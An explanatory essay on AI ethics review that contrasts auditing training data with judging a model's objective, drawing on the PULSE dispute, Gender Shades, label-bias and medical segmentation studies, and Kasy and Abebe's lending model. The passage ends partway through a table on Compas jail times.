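# Training data or objective: what AI ethics review should examine

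## How a decision system is built, and where a reviewer can look

Many organisations now use trained models to help decide how they treat people. Banks use them to score loan applicants, hospitals to pick patients for extra care, employers to sort job applications, and cities to choose which benefit claims to investigate. A trained model is a formula whose numbers a computer has adjusted to fit past cases, so that the formula can predict something about a new one. AI ethics review examines these systems for harm and unfair treatment, before or after an organisation starts using them.

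Reviewers disagree about where unfairness comes from, so they look in different places. Some start with the training data, the recorded cases the model learned from. Others start with the objective, the mathematical statement of what the model should achieve. A third group thinks both approaches are too narrow and wants to review the institution that uses the system. To follow this disagreement, a reader needs to know something about how people build these systems.

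### From a goal to a decision

Suppose a city pays housing benefit, and its investigators have time to check one application in four. The city wants a model to help choose which ones to check. Amsterdam built a real tool for a similar job. The goal, in ordinary words, is to pay every resident what the rules allow and no more.

A computer can't work on that sentence directly, so the city's analysts pick a target variable, the outcome that the model will predict. Here it is whether a full check would find that the city is about to pay too much. For training data, they use 5,000 applications that investigators checked in earlier years. Each case consists of features, such as household size, rent and declared income, and a label, which records whether the investigator found an overpayment. A computer fits the model to these cases. The model then gives each new application a score between 0 and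 1, and a higher score means that an overpayment is more likely. The city sets a threshold, say 0.6. Investigators check every application that scores above it, and the rest go straight to payment.

The target variable is narrower than the goal. A resident who forgets to declare a child receives too little, which is a failure under the goal, but the target variable covers only overpayments, so even a model that predicted it perfectly would not help her. The objective consists of the target variable, a loss function (explained below) and any constraints. It differs from the goal because it can leave out part of what the organisation wanted.

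Researchers call the translation of a goal into a prediction task "problem formulation". The same goal can lead to several objectives, which treat people differently. Passi and Barocas (2019), in *Problem Formulation and Fairness*, describe an employer who wants "good" sales staff and ends up predicting sales figures because they are easy to monitor. Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018), in *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, considers an employer who chooses punctuality instead. If poorer people live further from work, and people with an immigrant background are poorer on average, that choice puts people with an immigrant background at a disadvantage even where they do the job better. *Toward Operationalizing Pipeline-aware ML Fairness* (2023) gives an example from lending, where "creditworthiness" becomes the probability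 of a missed payment. Such a measurable stand-in is called a proxy. One American health algorithm used future medical cost as a proxy for the need for care.

### The training formula and three kinds of review

Training comes down to one instruction: choose the model that makes the average loss over the recorded cases as small as possible. In symbols,

choose *f* to minimise (1/*n*) × [loss(*f*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + … + loss(*f*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

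Here *n* is the number of recorded cases, *x*₁ stands for the features of the first case and *y*₁ is its label, which is 1 if the investigator found an overpayment and 0 if not. The model *f* gives that case the score *f*(*x*₁). The loss function measures how bad each prediction error is. A common loss function squares the gap between score and label, so a score of 0.9 gives a loss of 0.01 if the label is 1 and 0.81 if it is 0. Analysts may add a constraint, for instance that errors must fall about equally on two groups, and the computer then picks the best model that satisfies it.

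Different reviews examine different parts of this.

| Part of the system | Place in the formula | Question for the reviewer | Kind of review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded cases | the *n* pairs of *x* and *y* | Do these cases resemble the people who will apply? | Data audit |
| Labels | each *y* | Did investigators record the truth? | Data audit |
| Target variable | what *y* stands for | Is overpayment the right thing to predict? | Objective review |
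| Loss function and average | loss, 1/*n* | Is a needless check as bad as a missed overpayment? | Objective review |
| Constraints | limits on *f* | Should the city cap the errors that fall on any one group? | Objective review |
| Decisions | none | Whom does the city check, and how often wrongly? | Outcome audit |

The label *y* is part of both the training data and the objective, and much of the later disagreement starts there. A data auditor asks whether the recorded value is accurate, while an objective reviewer asks whether an accurate value would be worth predicting. Suresh and Guttag (2019) make finer divisions in *A Framework for Understanding Sources of Harm*, identifying seven sources of harm between data collection and deployment.

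An outcome audit compares a system's decisions or errors across groups. It examines neither the data nor the objective, so the auditor can do it without seeing how the system was built. The best-known case is Gender Shades, a project by Joy Buolamwini of the MIT Media Lab and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru. Synced's *Yann LeCun Quits Twitter Amid Acrimonious Exchanges on AI Bias* (2020) recounts that they found commercial face-analysis software less accurate for darker-skinned women than for lighter-skinned men.

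### Counting right and wrong decisions

An outcome audit usually starts from a confusion matrix, a table that sorts decisions by what the system did and what was true. Suppose the city's tool scores 100 applications, and 20 of them contain an overpayment.

| | Overpayment | No overpayment |
|---|---|---|
| Tool flags the application | 15 (true positives) | 10 (false positives) |
| Tool passes the application | 5 (false negatives) | 70 (true negatives) |

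The ten false positives are households that are investigated despite doing nothing wrong. The five false negatives cost the city money. If the city hired more investigators and lowered its threshold to 0.4, the tool might flag 40 applications and catch 18 of the 20 overpayments, but 22 blameless households would be investigated. The city can change the threshold without changing the training data or the objective, so a reviewer who reads only the training formula will miss that decision.

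To look for unequal treatment, the auditor draws up one matrix per group. Suppose 50 of the applications come from the north of the city and 50 from the south, and each group includes 10 overpayments. In the north, the tool flags 8 of the 10 overpayments and 2 of the 40 correct applications. In the south, it flags 7 overpayments and 8 correct applications. An applicant from the south who filled in the form correctly is therefore four times as likely to face an investigation as one from the north.

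These counts show a disparity but not its cause. Investigators in earlier years may have been more likely to record honest mistakes as overpayments in the south, which would be a fault in the labels. Or incomes there may vary more from month to month, making overpayments harder to predict, and a formula that counts only the average error does not prevent errors from being concentrated in one district. A review of the objective would cover that second problem.

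Filling in the matrix also requires knowing which applications actually led to overpayments. The city learns this only where an investigator has looked, so to fill in the bottom row it would have to check a random sample of the applications that the tool passed. Bad labels also make the matrix less reliable because, as Passi and Barocas point out, nobody can tell when the model is wrong if the test cases contain the same mistakes as the training cases.

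### Who does the reviewing

Company teams usually have the best access because they can see the data, code and design documents, but they answer to the firm whose product they review. University boards review research on human subjects before it begins, and may never see a tool that a city buys from a vendor. Zuiderveen Borgesius looks to public bodies, specifically equality bodies and human rights monitors, to press for better enforcement of existing discrimination law. Outside auditors, such as academics and journalists, often see only a system's outputs, so an outcome audit may be the only review they can do, whatever they believe about the source of the problem.

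### The PULSE dispute of 2020

The disagreement became public in June 2020 over *PULSE* (Menon, Damian and colleagues, 2020), a method for turning a tiny, blurred photograph of a face into a sharp one. Many sharp faces shrink to the same blur, so any such program has to choose among them. Earlier programs minimised the pixel-by-pixel difference from the true photograph. When that difference is measured by squared error, the best answer is a weighted average of all the faces that fit, which looks smeared. *PULSE* changed the objective. It searches the output of StyleGAN, a face generator trained on photographs from Flickr, for a realistic face that shrinks back to the blurred original.

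On 20 June a Twitter user posted the tool's version of a blurred Barack Obama, which showed a white man. Brad Wyble, a professor at Penn State University, called the image evidence of the dangers of bias in AI. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's chief AI scientist, replied, "ML [machine learning] systems are biased when data is biased." He wrote that the generator had learned mainly from pictures of white people, and that the same system trained on a dataset from Senegal would make everyone look African. Synced reported that Gebru, by then co-lead of Google's ethical AI team, answered, "You can't just reduce harms caused by ML to dataset bias."

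LeCun and Gebru both looked beyond the data and the objective. In tweets that The Gradient, an online magazine on AI, collected, LeCun denied that he blamed data alone and listed five causes of bias: the data, the features, the model's architecture, the objective function and the way people deploy the system. He did hold that the data explained this particular case, and that data had become the main source of bias now that models learn their own features from raw input. In a tutorial that month, which VentureBeat quoted, Gebru said that "fairness is not just about data sets, and it's not just about math", and that it concerns society as well. That view places her closer to the people who want to review institutions.

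Another researcher, El Mahdi El Mhamdi, blamed the objective, tweeting that a system trained on the whole American population would make almost everyone look white under a loss based on the average error, while a loss based on the median might let more people look Black. The tweet cited no experiment, and the example is doubtful because a median tends to follow the majority more closely than an average does. But people could test the broader claim that design choices matter as well as data.

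In tests added to their paper, Menon and colleagues varied the region that PULSE searches and tried many random starting points, but neither seemed to have an effect. That left StyleGAN, the face generator, as the remaining explanation, and they cited a count in which 72.6 per cent of its faces were white. The artist Mario Klingemann disagreed and blamed the way PULSE selects a face. He got more non-white faces from the same generator by starting the search from different random places, according to The Verge's *What a machine learning tool that turns Obama white can (and can't) …* (2020).

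Later experiments partly support both sides. In *Fairness for Image Generation with Uncertain Sensitive Attributes*, Jalal, Karmalkar and colleagues (2021) ran PULSE with a generator trained on 80 per cent dogs and 20 per cent cats. It turned 80 per cent of the cats into dogs and only 2 per cent of the dogs into cats. When cats were the majority, the pattern reversed. The direction of the error followed the data, as LeCun said, but the errors were much more lopsided than the data. The paper explains why with a short calculation. If a cat is only twice as likely as a dog to produce even the most cat-like blur, weighting by how common the animals are gives 0.8 × 1 for dog against 0.2 × 2 for cat, so dog is the better guess, with a probability of two thirds. A program built to be right as often as possible will therefore draw a dog every time. When the researchers instead drew an answer at random,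 in proportion to its probability, they got roughly as many errors on cats as on dogs from the same unbalanced data.

*Benchmarking the Fairness of Image Upsampling Methods* (Laszkiewicz, Daunhawer and colleagues, 2024) came closest to trying LeCun's Senegal experiment. The researchers trained five methods twice, once on faces that were more than 80 per cent white and once on a set balanced across seven racial categories. Three of the five scored as follows on one of the study's measures, where zero means that the method preserves race equally often for every group.

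| Method | Mostly white training set | Balanced training set |
|---|---|---|
| PULSE | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| DDRM, a diffusion model | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Posterior Sampling, Jalal and colleagues' method | 0.05 | 0.04 |

Balanced data helped, and it improved DDRM enormously. PULSE also improved but came last of the five methods on the balanced set. When the inputs were too blurred to show race, the retrained PULSE produced no white faces, and a classifier labelled almost all of the faces it did produce Southeast Asian or Latino. The methods differ in architecture and search procedure as well as in objective, so the experiment shows that design matters but doesn't isolate the effect of the objective.

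In April 2021, ten months after the PULSE exchange, Sara Hooker made a more general argument about design in *Moving Beyond "Algorithmic Bias is a Data Problem"* (Hooker, 2021). She rejects the belief that a model merely reflects the bias in its dataset, arguing that some designs do more harm than others and that changing the design can be cheaper than collecting comprehensive data. She also argues that repairs such as reweighting, which makes some training cases count for more than others, require the developer to know in advance which sensitive characteristic is behind the problem. The developer must also have complete records of that characteristic and of everything that could stand in for it, as a postcode can for race. According to a summary of the essay by the research group FinRegLab, her examples of design choices are the length of training and differential privacy, a technique that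 adds noise to protect individual records. Both can change a model's accuracy for under-represented groups. In a Twitter thread that Raicu quotes in *On Biased Humans and Algorithms*, Hooker also mentions objective functions, alongside architecture and other settings. Her argument supports looking beyond the data, but the objective is only one of the design choices it covers.

In *Fuck the Algorithm*, the philosopher Catherine Stinson (2022) distinguishes where a bias is located from who is responsible for it, which the Twitter exchange did not do. Finding bias in a dataset does not settle whether the people who gathered it were careless. Stinson also describes a case that better data could not have fixed. In 2020, Toronto-area school boards assigned pupils to online classes in alphabetical order and then ran short of teachers. Pupils whose surnames began with Z, most of them Chinese-Canadian,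 waited two extra weeks for lessons. The names were accurate and no trained model was involved. The harm occurred because the school boards used the alphabet to ration teachers.

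## The case for auditing the training data

The Toronto school boards had accurate records and used them badly. People who favour data audits worry more about organisations that have reasonable aims but whose records are wrong or leave people out. One of them is Alice Xiang, who was Sony Group's head of AI governance when AIhub's *Interview with Alice Xiang* (2025) appeared. *Mirror, Mirror, on the Wall, Who's the Fairest of Them All?* (Xiang, 2024) compares a trained model to a mirror because it reflects the patterns in its data. Developers can therefore shape the model by choosing its data carefully, which Xiang calls data curation. She lists it alongside two other remedies, changing the algorithm and restricting where people may use it.

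Data audits are practical because an auditor can count how many training cases come from each group and check a sample of labels against a more careful measurement. If the labels are wrong, the organisation can correct them and retrain the model. None of this requires agreement about what the organisation's goals should be. In the housing-benefit example, a councillor who wants more investigations and one who wants none can both accept that a case labelled "overpayment" should be one in which the city paid too much.

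A flaw in one dataset can also affect many systems, because many developers may train on the same data. Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues (2018), in *Datasheets for Datasets*, compare faulty data to a faulty capacitor that upsets a whole circuit. They cite research which found that many people in industry look at the dataset first when they try to fix a biased system, though they often struggle to tell where the problem began. Gebru rejected LeCun's focus on data in the PULSE dispute, but she co-wrote two of the best-known works on checking data.

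### People missing from the data

Xiang's example of sampling bias is StreetBump, a phone app that a Boston start-up launched in 2012. It used the phone's motion sensor and location to detect potholes, so that the city would know where to send repair crews. People in poorer neighbourhoods were less likely to own smartphones, so the app recorded too few potholes there. Checking each recorded pothole would not have revealed the problem, because the problem was that other potholes were missing from the data.

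Face-analysis software had a similar gap, which the standard tests did not reveal. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) examined two benchmarks, sets of photographs that developers use to measure accuracy. Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 per cent of one and 86.2 per cent of the other. Darker-skinned women made up only 4.4 per cent of the first, so a program could fail badly on them and still score well.

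Buolamwini and Gebru built a more balanced test from official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament in Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. A dermatologist classified each person's skin type. In spring 2017, Buolamwini and Gebru ran three commercial programs that label a face as male or female on the portraits. Overall accuracy was between 88 and 94 per cent. The error rate for lighter-skinned men was at most 0.8 per cent. For darker-skinned women it was 20.8 per cent with Microsoft's program, 34.5 per cent with Face++ and 34.7 per cent with IBM's. The same pattern appeared in the South African portraits alone, which had consistent lighting and poses, so poor photographs did not explain the difference.

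A follow-up audit repeated the test in August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions. The table gives the gap between the highest and lowest group error rates, in percentage points.

| Company | May 2017 | August 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 | 1.5 |
| Face++ | 33.7 | 3.6 |
| IBM | 34.4 | 16.7 |

Overall error fell as well, so the companies did not narrow the gaps by making the software worse for everyone else. In the second audit, Amazon and Kairos, which the first had left out, misclassified 31.4 and 22.5 per cent of darker-skinned women respectively, and no lighter-skinned men. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of better data when they announced their updates, but neither disclosed exactly what it had changed. The two audits are therefore good evidence that companies could shrink these gaps quickly, but weaker evidence that new data was the reason.

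In 2019 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology tested 189 other face programs, most of which try to decide whether two photographs show the same person, and found that the majority performed differently across groups. Depending on the program, false matches were 10 to 100 times as common for Asian and African-American faces as for white ones. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that differences between groups were falling among the latest programs that guess a person's age.

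The newest large test set is Sony's Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, or FHIBE. In *Fair human-centric image dataset for ethical AI benchmarking*, Xiang, Andrews and colleagues (2025) used it to test existing models on eight tasks, such as finding a face in a photograph. Older people, people with darker skin and people of African ancestry appeared more often among the groups with the worst results. But the pattern varied a good deal between models. One face detector did worst on a group of men of African ancestry and another on a group of men of European ancestry.

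### Past decisions as labels

Many organisations have no record of the outcome they want to predict. An employer never learns how the applicants it rejected would have performed, so it may train a model on its managers' past choices instead. If those managers favoured men, the training labels will be biased towards men.

Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026), in *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings*, studied how such label bias gets into a model. They took 1,112 applications to a master's programme in public policy, each scored from 4 to 20 by admissions officers. They treated these scores as correct, then biased them by adding points to men's scores and subtracting points from women's. A language model turned each application's text into an embedding, a list of about 1,000 numbers that represents its content. The researchers trained a second model to predict the biased scores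 from these numbers, without giving it the applicants' gender.

To measure the result, they rewrote applications in male and female versions, changing names, pronouns and details such as membership of a fraternity. The model's bias is the average difference between the scores it predicts for the two versions. With labels spoiled in this way,

bias = *m* + 2 × *b* × *g*

Here *b* is the average number of points added for men and taken from women. *g* measures how clearly the embedding reveals gender, as the rise in the estimated probability that the applicant is male when the male version of an application replaces the female one. *m* is the bias the model would have had with correct scores. In this dataset *g* was 0.91, close to its maximum of 1, and *m* was −0.64, a slight tilt against men. If *b* is 1, the same application scores −0.64 + 2 × 1 × 0.91 = 1.18 points higher when it seems to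 come from a man. With *b* at 2.5, a programme that admitted the top fifth of applicants on the model's ranking would have taken almost no women, and the admitted class would have been weaker as measured by the original scores.

Removing names, pronouns and other obvious signs of gender from the applications did not remove every clue to it. Given one application from a man and one from a woman, a program could still tell which was which 81 per cent of the time.

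An ordinary accuracy test would not have caught the fault either. The model that used the full embedding predicted the spoiled scores better than one that used only relevant qualifications, but it predicted the original scores worse, so a developer who tested both against the recorded labels would have picked the wrong model.

Because the researchers added the bias themselves, their experiment can't measure how common label bias is. They found no significant gender gap in the programme's real scores after accounting for qualifications. They also warn that missing features can look like biased labels. Amazon built a hiring tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's", and most accounts blame the company's past hiring decisions. Isley and colleagues point out that a model could learn the same penalty from fair decisions if its data left out job-relevant qualities that differ between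 men and women.

### Measurements that are worse for some groups

Labels can be less accurate for one group even if nobody has treated it unfairly. Software that outlines breast tumours on MRI scans performs worse for younger women. Researchers commonly attribute this to denser breast tissue, which can also hide a tumour's edges from radiologists.

Parikh, Das and Feragen (2025), in *Investigating Label Bias and Representational Sources of Age-Related Disparities in Medical Segmentation*, used a public set of 1,506 breast cancer cases in which each tumour has two outlines, one from expert radiologists and one from a program. They treated the experts' outlines as correct and found that the program drew a good outline only 70 per cent as often for women aged 40 or under as for women aged 55 or over. Many medical datasets contain only outlines that software helped to draw, so a developer who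 used one would have nothing better to compare them with.

The researchers then trained a new model on the experts' outlines, using equal numbers of younger, middle-aged and older patients. They compared the model's outlines with both the experts' and the program's, using the Dice score, which runs from 0 for no overlap to 1 for a perfect match. Measured against the experts' outlines, the model scored 0.040 higher on average for older patients than for younger ones. Measured against the program's outlines, the difference was 0.056, which is 40 per cent larger.

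The researchers call this a "biased ruler". It gives the data auditor a strong argument against relying on outcome audits alone, because the faulty labels exaggerated a real disparity in this case, and labels with a different pattern of mistakes could hide one.

### Decisions that create the next round of data

Some faults keep coming back because the organisation's own decisions determine what it records. Suppose two districts have the same amount of drug dealing, but police patrolled the north more heavily last year and made 60 of their 100 arrests there. A model trained on those arrests predicts that 60 per cent of next year's will happen in the north. The police divide their patrols accordingly, and because arrests follow patrols, 60 per cent are in the north again. The prediction looks accurate, and retraining the model on the new data doesn't change it. If the police instead send extra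 patrols to whichever district ranks higher, the north's share will grow every year.

Prospect's *How to make better algorithms* (2022) argues that updating Compas, a program that estimates whether criminal defendants will reoffend, with new arrest records would not fix its data, because the new records would contain the same racial skew. Black Americans are five times as likely as white Americans to be arrested. For drug offences, at least, behaviour does not explain the difference, because the two groups use drugs at similar rates. The article relies on national arrest rates and does not track one police force's records as a model is repeatedly retrained on them, so it supports the claim that the skew carries over but does not measure the size of the effect.

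Data auditors can detect this fault by comparing arrests with an independent measure, such as a survey of drug use, but they can't easily repair it. Prospect suggests that a fair version of Compas would need a great deal of arrest data from American communities without racial injustice. Xiang accepts the general point. In her terms, a representative dataset keeps the mirror from being warped, but an accurate reflection of an unjust society will still show the injustice.

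The training data is easier to repair when the organisation controls its own checks. The random checks the city needs for its confusion matrix would also provide labels for people the model did not flag.

A similar loop arises when developers use one model's output to label the data for the next, as medical imaging teams increasingly do to save experts' time. Parikh and colleagues trained a model on tumour outlines produced by another model instead of by experts, and the gap between older and younger patients grew by two thirds.

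### The steps of an audit

An audit starts by establishing where the data came from and whether the people in them agreed to this use. Efforts to reduce bias in face analysis show why consent belongs in a fairness review. In 2018 IBM released Diversity in Faces, a varied set of Flickr photographs that researchers could use to check for bias. Xiang recounts that IBM was then sued under an Illinois law on biometric data because the people pictured had not consented. Microsoft and Google were sued for using the set, and IBM withdrew it. Prospect reports an allegation that Google's contractors offered homeless people with dark skin $5 gift cards for pictures of their faces.

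Xiang thinks the best approach is usually to collect new data for the purpose, in conditions like those where the system will work. FHIBE is her team's attempt, with 10,318 images of 1,981 people from 81 countries and areas. The people pictured gave informed consent, can withdraw their images without losing their pay, and earned a median of 12 times the local minimum wage. To produce the dataset, the team bought 28,703 images for about $308,500 and spent around $450,000 more on quality checks, legal work and a data platform. The total was about $74 per released image, excluding staff pay. Sony lets people use FHIBE to test models but not to train them, except in work on detecting or reducing bias. Xiang and colleagues say researchers still need to find a way to collect data like this on the scale that training requires.

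The auditor also has to count who is in the data, which means choosing the groups to count. Hutiri and Hoag (2025), in *Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark (FHIBE) Datasheet*, report that the team aimed for roughly equal numbers in 50 groups defined by age, pronouns and ancestry. It ended up with too many younger people and people of African or Asian ancestry, and too few older people. Adding skin tone and finer regions of ancestry divides the images into 1,234 groups, half of which have nine images or fewer, too few for a reliable error rate.

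Counting the people in a dataset won't reveal every problem with its coverage. When Xiang and colleagues tested programs that detect people in photographs, accuracy was higher for darker skin on FHIBE but higher for lighter skin on FACET, an existing benchmark. They traced much of the difference in FHIBE to photographs in which part of the body was hidden. When they retested one detector using only images with most of the body visible, they found no significant difference between skin tones.

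Checking labels requires a better measure than the one that produced them. The city could ask senior investigators to re-examine 100 old "overpayment" cases from each district, without telling them which district a case came from. If they overturned 5 of the northern labels and 20 of the southern ones, the city would know that its records overstate the problem in the south. Auditors can check tumour outlines in the same way, against outlines drawn by expert radiologists. In hiring and admissions there may be no better measure, as Isley and colleagues acknowledge, and the auditor may have to look for indirect signs of bias.

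The auditor's findings should stay with the dataset, so that later users know about its faults. Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset come with a datasheet, like those for electronic components. Their questions cover the dataset's purpose and contents, how its creators collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who will distribute and maintain it. They worded the questions to discourage yes-or-no answers, and they want dataset creators to write the answers by hand, because the work makes them think about what they are doing. They also say that a datasheet does not prove what a dataset contains or that its labels measure what they are supposed to measure. An auditor therefore has to check the data as well as read the datasheet.

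*AI Data Development* (2025) turns the datasheet into a scorecard. A clear statement of purpose earns 1 point, a vague one 0 and a missing one −1. Scores make datasets easier to compare, but a bad purpose would also earn the point if it were clearly stated. Gebru and colleagues had also said their questions should not become a checklist.

Yalta and Yalta (2026), in *Smart Data Portfolios*, would go beyond requiring documentation. Article 10 of the EU AI Act sets rules for the training data of high-risk systems, but the two economists think institutions lack a method for choosing and justifying their data. Under their scheme, a regulator would decide which categories of data a company may use and how much each may contribute to training. The company could then choose any model, much as a bank chooses its own strategy within limits on risk. Regulators would stay out of model design but would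 still have to deal with objectives, because the scheme ranks mixtures of data partly by how well a model performs after training on them, and somebody has to decide what counts as performing well.

### Repair, and when balancing is not enough

The right repair depends on the fault. An organisation can collect more cases from a missing group, correct bad labels, or reweight its existing cases. Reweighting is mathematically a way of changing the loss function. Tools such as AEquity, for health data, help developers decide what to fix. After retraining, the auditor compares the groups again, using labels that passed the earlier check.

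Critics object that the most familiar fix, adding data until every group is equally represented, does not always reduce the disparity. The tumour study supports them. Parikh and colleagues trained several versions of their model, all with equal numbers of patients in each age group, and scored them against the experts' outlines.

| Training data | Dice score gap, older minus younger |
|---|---|
| Experts' outlines | 0.040 |
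| Experts' outlines, with the same mix of easy and hard cases at each age | 0.036 |
| Program's outlines for younger patients' easiest cases | 0.042 |
| Program's outlines for older patients' easiest cases | 0.057 |
| Program's outlines for everyone | 0.066 |

Training on equal numbers of younger and older women left a gap between the two groups, and matching the mix of easy and hard cases barely reduced it. The researchers think the hard cases differ in kind between the groups. Younger women's tumours were 66 per cent larger on average and varied more in size. The study did not include a model trained on unequal numbers, so it cannot show whether balancing by age had already helped.

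The researchers also concluded that sensitivity to label quality did not explain the gap, because swapping in the program's outlines for the easiest cases had little effect. That test is weak because they had defined those cases as ones in which the program's outline was already good, and one of the two swaps did widen the gap.

The last row of the table supports auditing the data. With equal numbers of patients at each age, the model trained on experts' outlines had a gap 40 per cent smaller than the one trained on the program's outlines, so better labels helped where further balancing did not. Balancing can work well in other settings, as it did for the diffusion model in Laszkiewicz and colleagues' experiments on blurred faces, so an auditor has to find out whether the labels or the balance is at fault before recommending a repair.

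Detailed test data make that easier. Xiang and colleagues found that three face-matching programs were less accurate for people who use the pronouns "she" and "her", and traced this to the greater variety of their hairstyles. They suggest making the programs cope better with changes of hairstyle instead of photographing more women, which would reduce privacy. A developer might do that by changing the model, in which case the data audit would have found the cause but not the solution.

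Isley and colleagues repaired their admissions model by changing its features and leaving the biased labels alone. With the programme's staff, they drew up a rubric of 396 measures relevant to the decision, covering areas such as coursework, work experience and referees' comments. A language model scored every application on each measure, and the prediction model learned from those scores, which they call a rubric embedding, instead of the full text. The scores revealed little about gender, so the model could no longer learn to favour men for being men. The difference between its predictions for male and female versions of an application fell almost to zero. Of the methods they compared, this one also admitted the most gender-balanced and best-qualified class, however much bias they had added.

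The repair worked less well when Isley and colleagues spoiled the labels differently, by adding points for degrees in economics, business and engineering, subjects that mostly men had studied. The rubric included the applicant's subject, so the model learned to overvalue those degrees and the quality of the admitted class fell. To correct that, the programme would have to decide how much an economics degree ought to count, and they say there is no consensus on which factors admissions should reward.

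## The case for judging the objective itself

How much an economics degree should count depends on what the master's programme is for, and checking its records can't settle that. Reviewers who start with the objective think that such questions matter most and that auditors usually skip them. Ragnedda and Ruiu (2026) observe in *AI Audits Need a Power Test, Not Just a Fairness Score* that most technical audits test whether a system performs consistently and whether its error rates differ between groups. A system can do well on both tests and still serve an unfair purpose.

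Suppose the city from the earlier example wants to cut its housing-benefit bill. Its analysts build a model that predicts which households would not appeal if their payments stopped, and the city stops paying the households with the highest scores. The city would be singling out people who are unlikely to appeal and taking away money they are entitled to. But if the records of past appeals are complete and the model is equally reliable in the north and the south, neither a data auditor nor an outcome auditor who compared error rates would find anything wrong.

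Ragnedda and Ruiu call the risk "bias laundering". An organisation turns a political choice about what to predict into a technical target, an auditor checks how well the system hits the target, and the policy reaches the public with the auditor's approval. An auditor who hides nothing can still contribute to this just by starting work after the organisation chose the objective.

### Kasy and Abebe's model

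The economist Maximilian Kasy and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe put this complaint into mathematical form in *Fairness, Equality, and Power in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2020). Their decision maker chooses whom to "treat", which can mean giving someone a loan, a job or a university place, so as to make this quantity as large as possible:

E[*W* × (*M* − *c*)]

*W* is 1 for a person who gets the treatment and 0 for a person who doesn't. *M* is what the decision maker gets back from treating that person, *c* is what the treatment costs, and E is the average over all applicants. Nobody can observe *M* in advance, so the decision maker trains a model to predict it. The best rule is to treat everyone whose predicted *M* is greater than *c*. Kasy and Abebe call *M* "merit", in quotation marks, because it measures only what the decision maker cares about.

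Suppose a lender pays out $900 now and asks for $1,000 in a year. In thousands of dollars, *c* is 0.9, and *M* is 1 for an applicant who would repay and 0 for one who would not. One hundred people apply from Hillside and another hundred from Dockside, which is poorer. The lender's model predicts repayment perfectly.

| | Hillside | Dockside |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants who would repay | 80 | 30 |
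| Applicants who get a loan | 80 | 30 |
| Borrowers who repay | 100% | 100% |
| Good applicants refused | 0% | 0% |
| All applicants refused | 20% | 70% |

One common fairness criterion, predictive parity, requires the people treated in each group to have the same average *M*. The lender turns away most of the poorer district but still meets this criterion, because every borrower in both districts repays. It also meets a second criterion, equal error rates, because it lends to everyone who would repay and nobody else.

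Different numbers would give the same result. If prediction is perfect and *M* can only be 0 or 1, a decision maker who maximises its own return treats everyone whose *M* is 1 and no one else. The average *M* among those treated is therefore 1 in every group, however few of them a group contains. The decision maker can fail the test only by not maximising, measuring *M* wrongly or predicting imperfectly. In slides with the same title as the paper, Abebe and Kasy (2021) write, "Only deviations from profit-maximization are 'unfair.'"

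The tests do catch some discrimination. Suppose the lender's staff dislike people from Dockside and turn away 20 of the 30 who would have repaid. The error rates are now far apart, and the lender has given up $2,000 in profit. An owner who cared about nothing but money would want to know about it. (Predictive parity would miss even this, because the ten people from Dockside who did get loans all repaid.)

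Real lenders can't predict perfectly, and then profit and fairness can come apart. If a lender approves everyone with at least a 90 per cent chance of repaying, its Hillside borrowers might average 97 per cent and its Dockside borrowers 92. It has used one threshold for everybody and maximised its expected profit, yet it fails predictive parity. Kasy (2024), in *Algorithmic bias and racial inequality*, replies that the conflict shrinks as profit approaches its maximum, and proves a limit. Among people who would repay, the gap between two groups' approval rates is at most

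*R* / min(*c*, 1 − *c*) × (1/*p*₁ + 1/*p*₂)

where *R* is the profit lost per applicant compared with perfect prediction, and *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the shares of all applicants who would repay and belong to each group. In the lending example, *p*₁ is 0.40, *p*₂ is 0.15 and the greatest possible profit is $55 per applicant. Losing $1 of it limits the gap to about 9 percentage points. Losing $10 limits it to 92 points, which is hardly a limit. A lender's own interest therefore guarantees a pass only when its predictions are close to perfect.

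A weaker form of the criticism still holds. Under both predictive parity and equal error rates, *M* counts as a good reason for treating people differently, even when the lender can only estimate it. An auditor who relies on these criteria has no cause to ask why 70 people in Dockside would not repay, or whether repayment alone should decide who gets credit. The criticism does not apply to some other criteria, such as demographic parity, which requires the lender to approve the same share of each group whatever their *M*. This lender would fail that test by 50 percentage points.

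Much current research still takes the organisation's goal as given. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) describes decision systems as designed to achieve the decision maker's goals, and looks for the best available combinations of goal achievement and fairness. This helps a lender that accepts it may have to give up some profit, but not a reviewer who doubts that the goal is acceptable.

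### Judging a system by its effect on people

A defender of the lender might say that it did the 70 people a favour, because a debt they could not repay would have made them poorer. Neither fairness test can show whether that is true. Kasy and Abebe's first alternative is to find out, by measuring what the system does to people's welfare. Each applicant has two possible outcomes, *Y*¹ with the treatment and *Y*⁰ without it, and the decision determines which of them happens:

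*Y* = *W* × *Y*¹ + (1 − *W*) × *Y*⁰

*Y* is an outcome that matters to the person, such as income, health or days in jail, whereas *M* is what matters to the decision maker. The reviewer compares the spread of *Y* across the population under the present system with its spread under an alternative.

The two approaches can lead to opposite conclusions. One of Kasy and Abebe's examples can be reduced to four workers, two of them from a group that starts one unit of income behind. Each group has one productive worker and one unproductive one. The employer receives a subsidy for hiring from the poorer group, so it hires both of that group's members and the productive worker from the other. The four incomes are 1, 1, 1 and 2. The employer fails the predictive parity test because only half of its hires from the poorer group are productive. When the government abolishes the subsidy, the employer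 hires only the two productive workers and passes the test, but incomes become less equal, at 0, 1, 1 and 2.

Kasy and Abebe also tried the comparison on Compas records, in which risk scores run from 1 to 10. They counted scores above 4 as high risk and estimated how each defendant's score affected time in jail. In one scenario, they lowered every Black defendant's score by one point and raised every white defendant's by one.

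| Scenario | High-risk defendants who reoffended (Black / white) | Average days in jail (Black / white) | Range covering the middle half of jail times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores adjusted by race | 67% / 55% | 49.1 / 36.9 | 23.8 days |
| Actual scores | 64% / 60% | 53.0 / 29.5 | 25.0 days |
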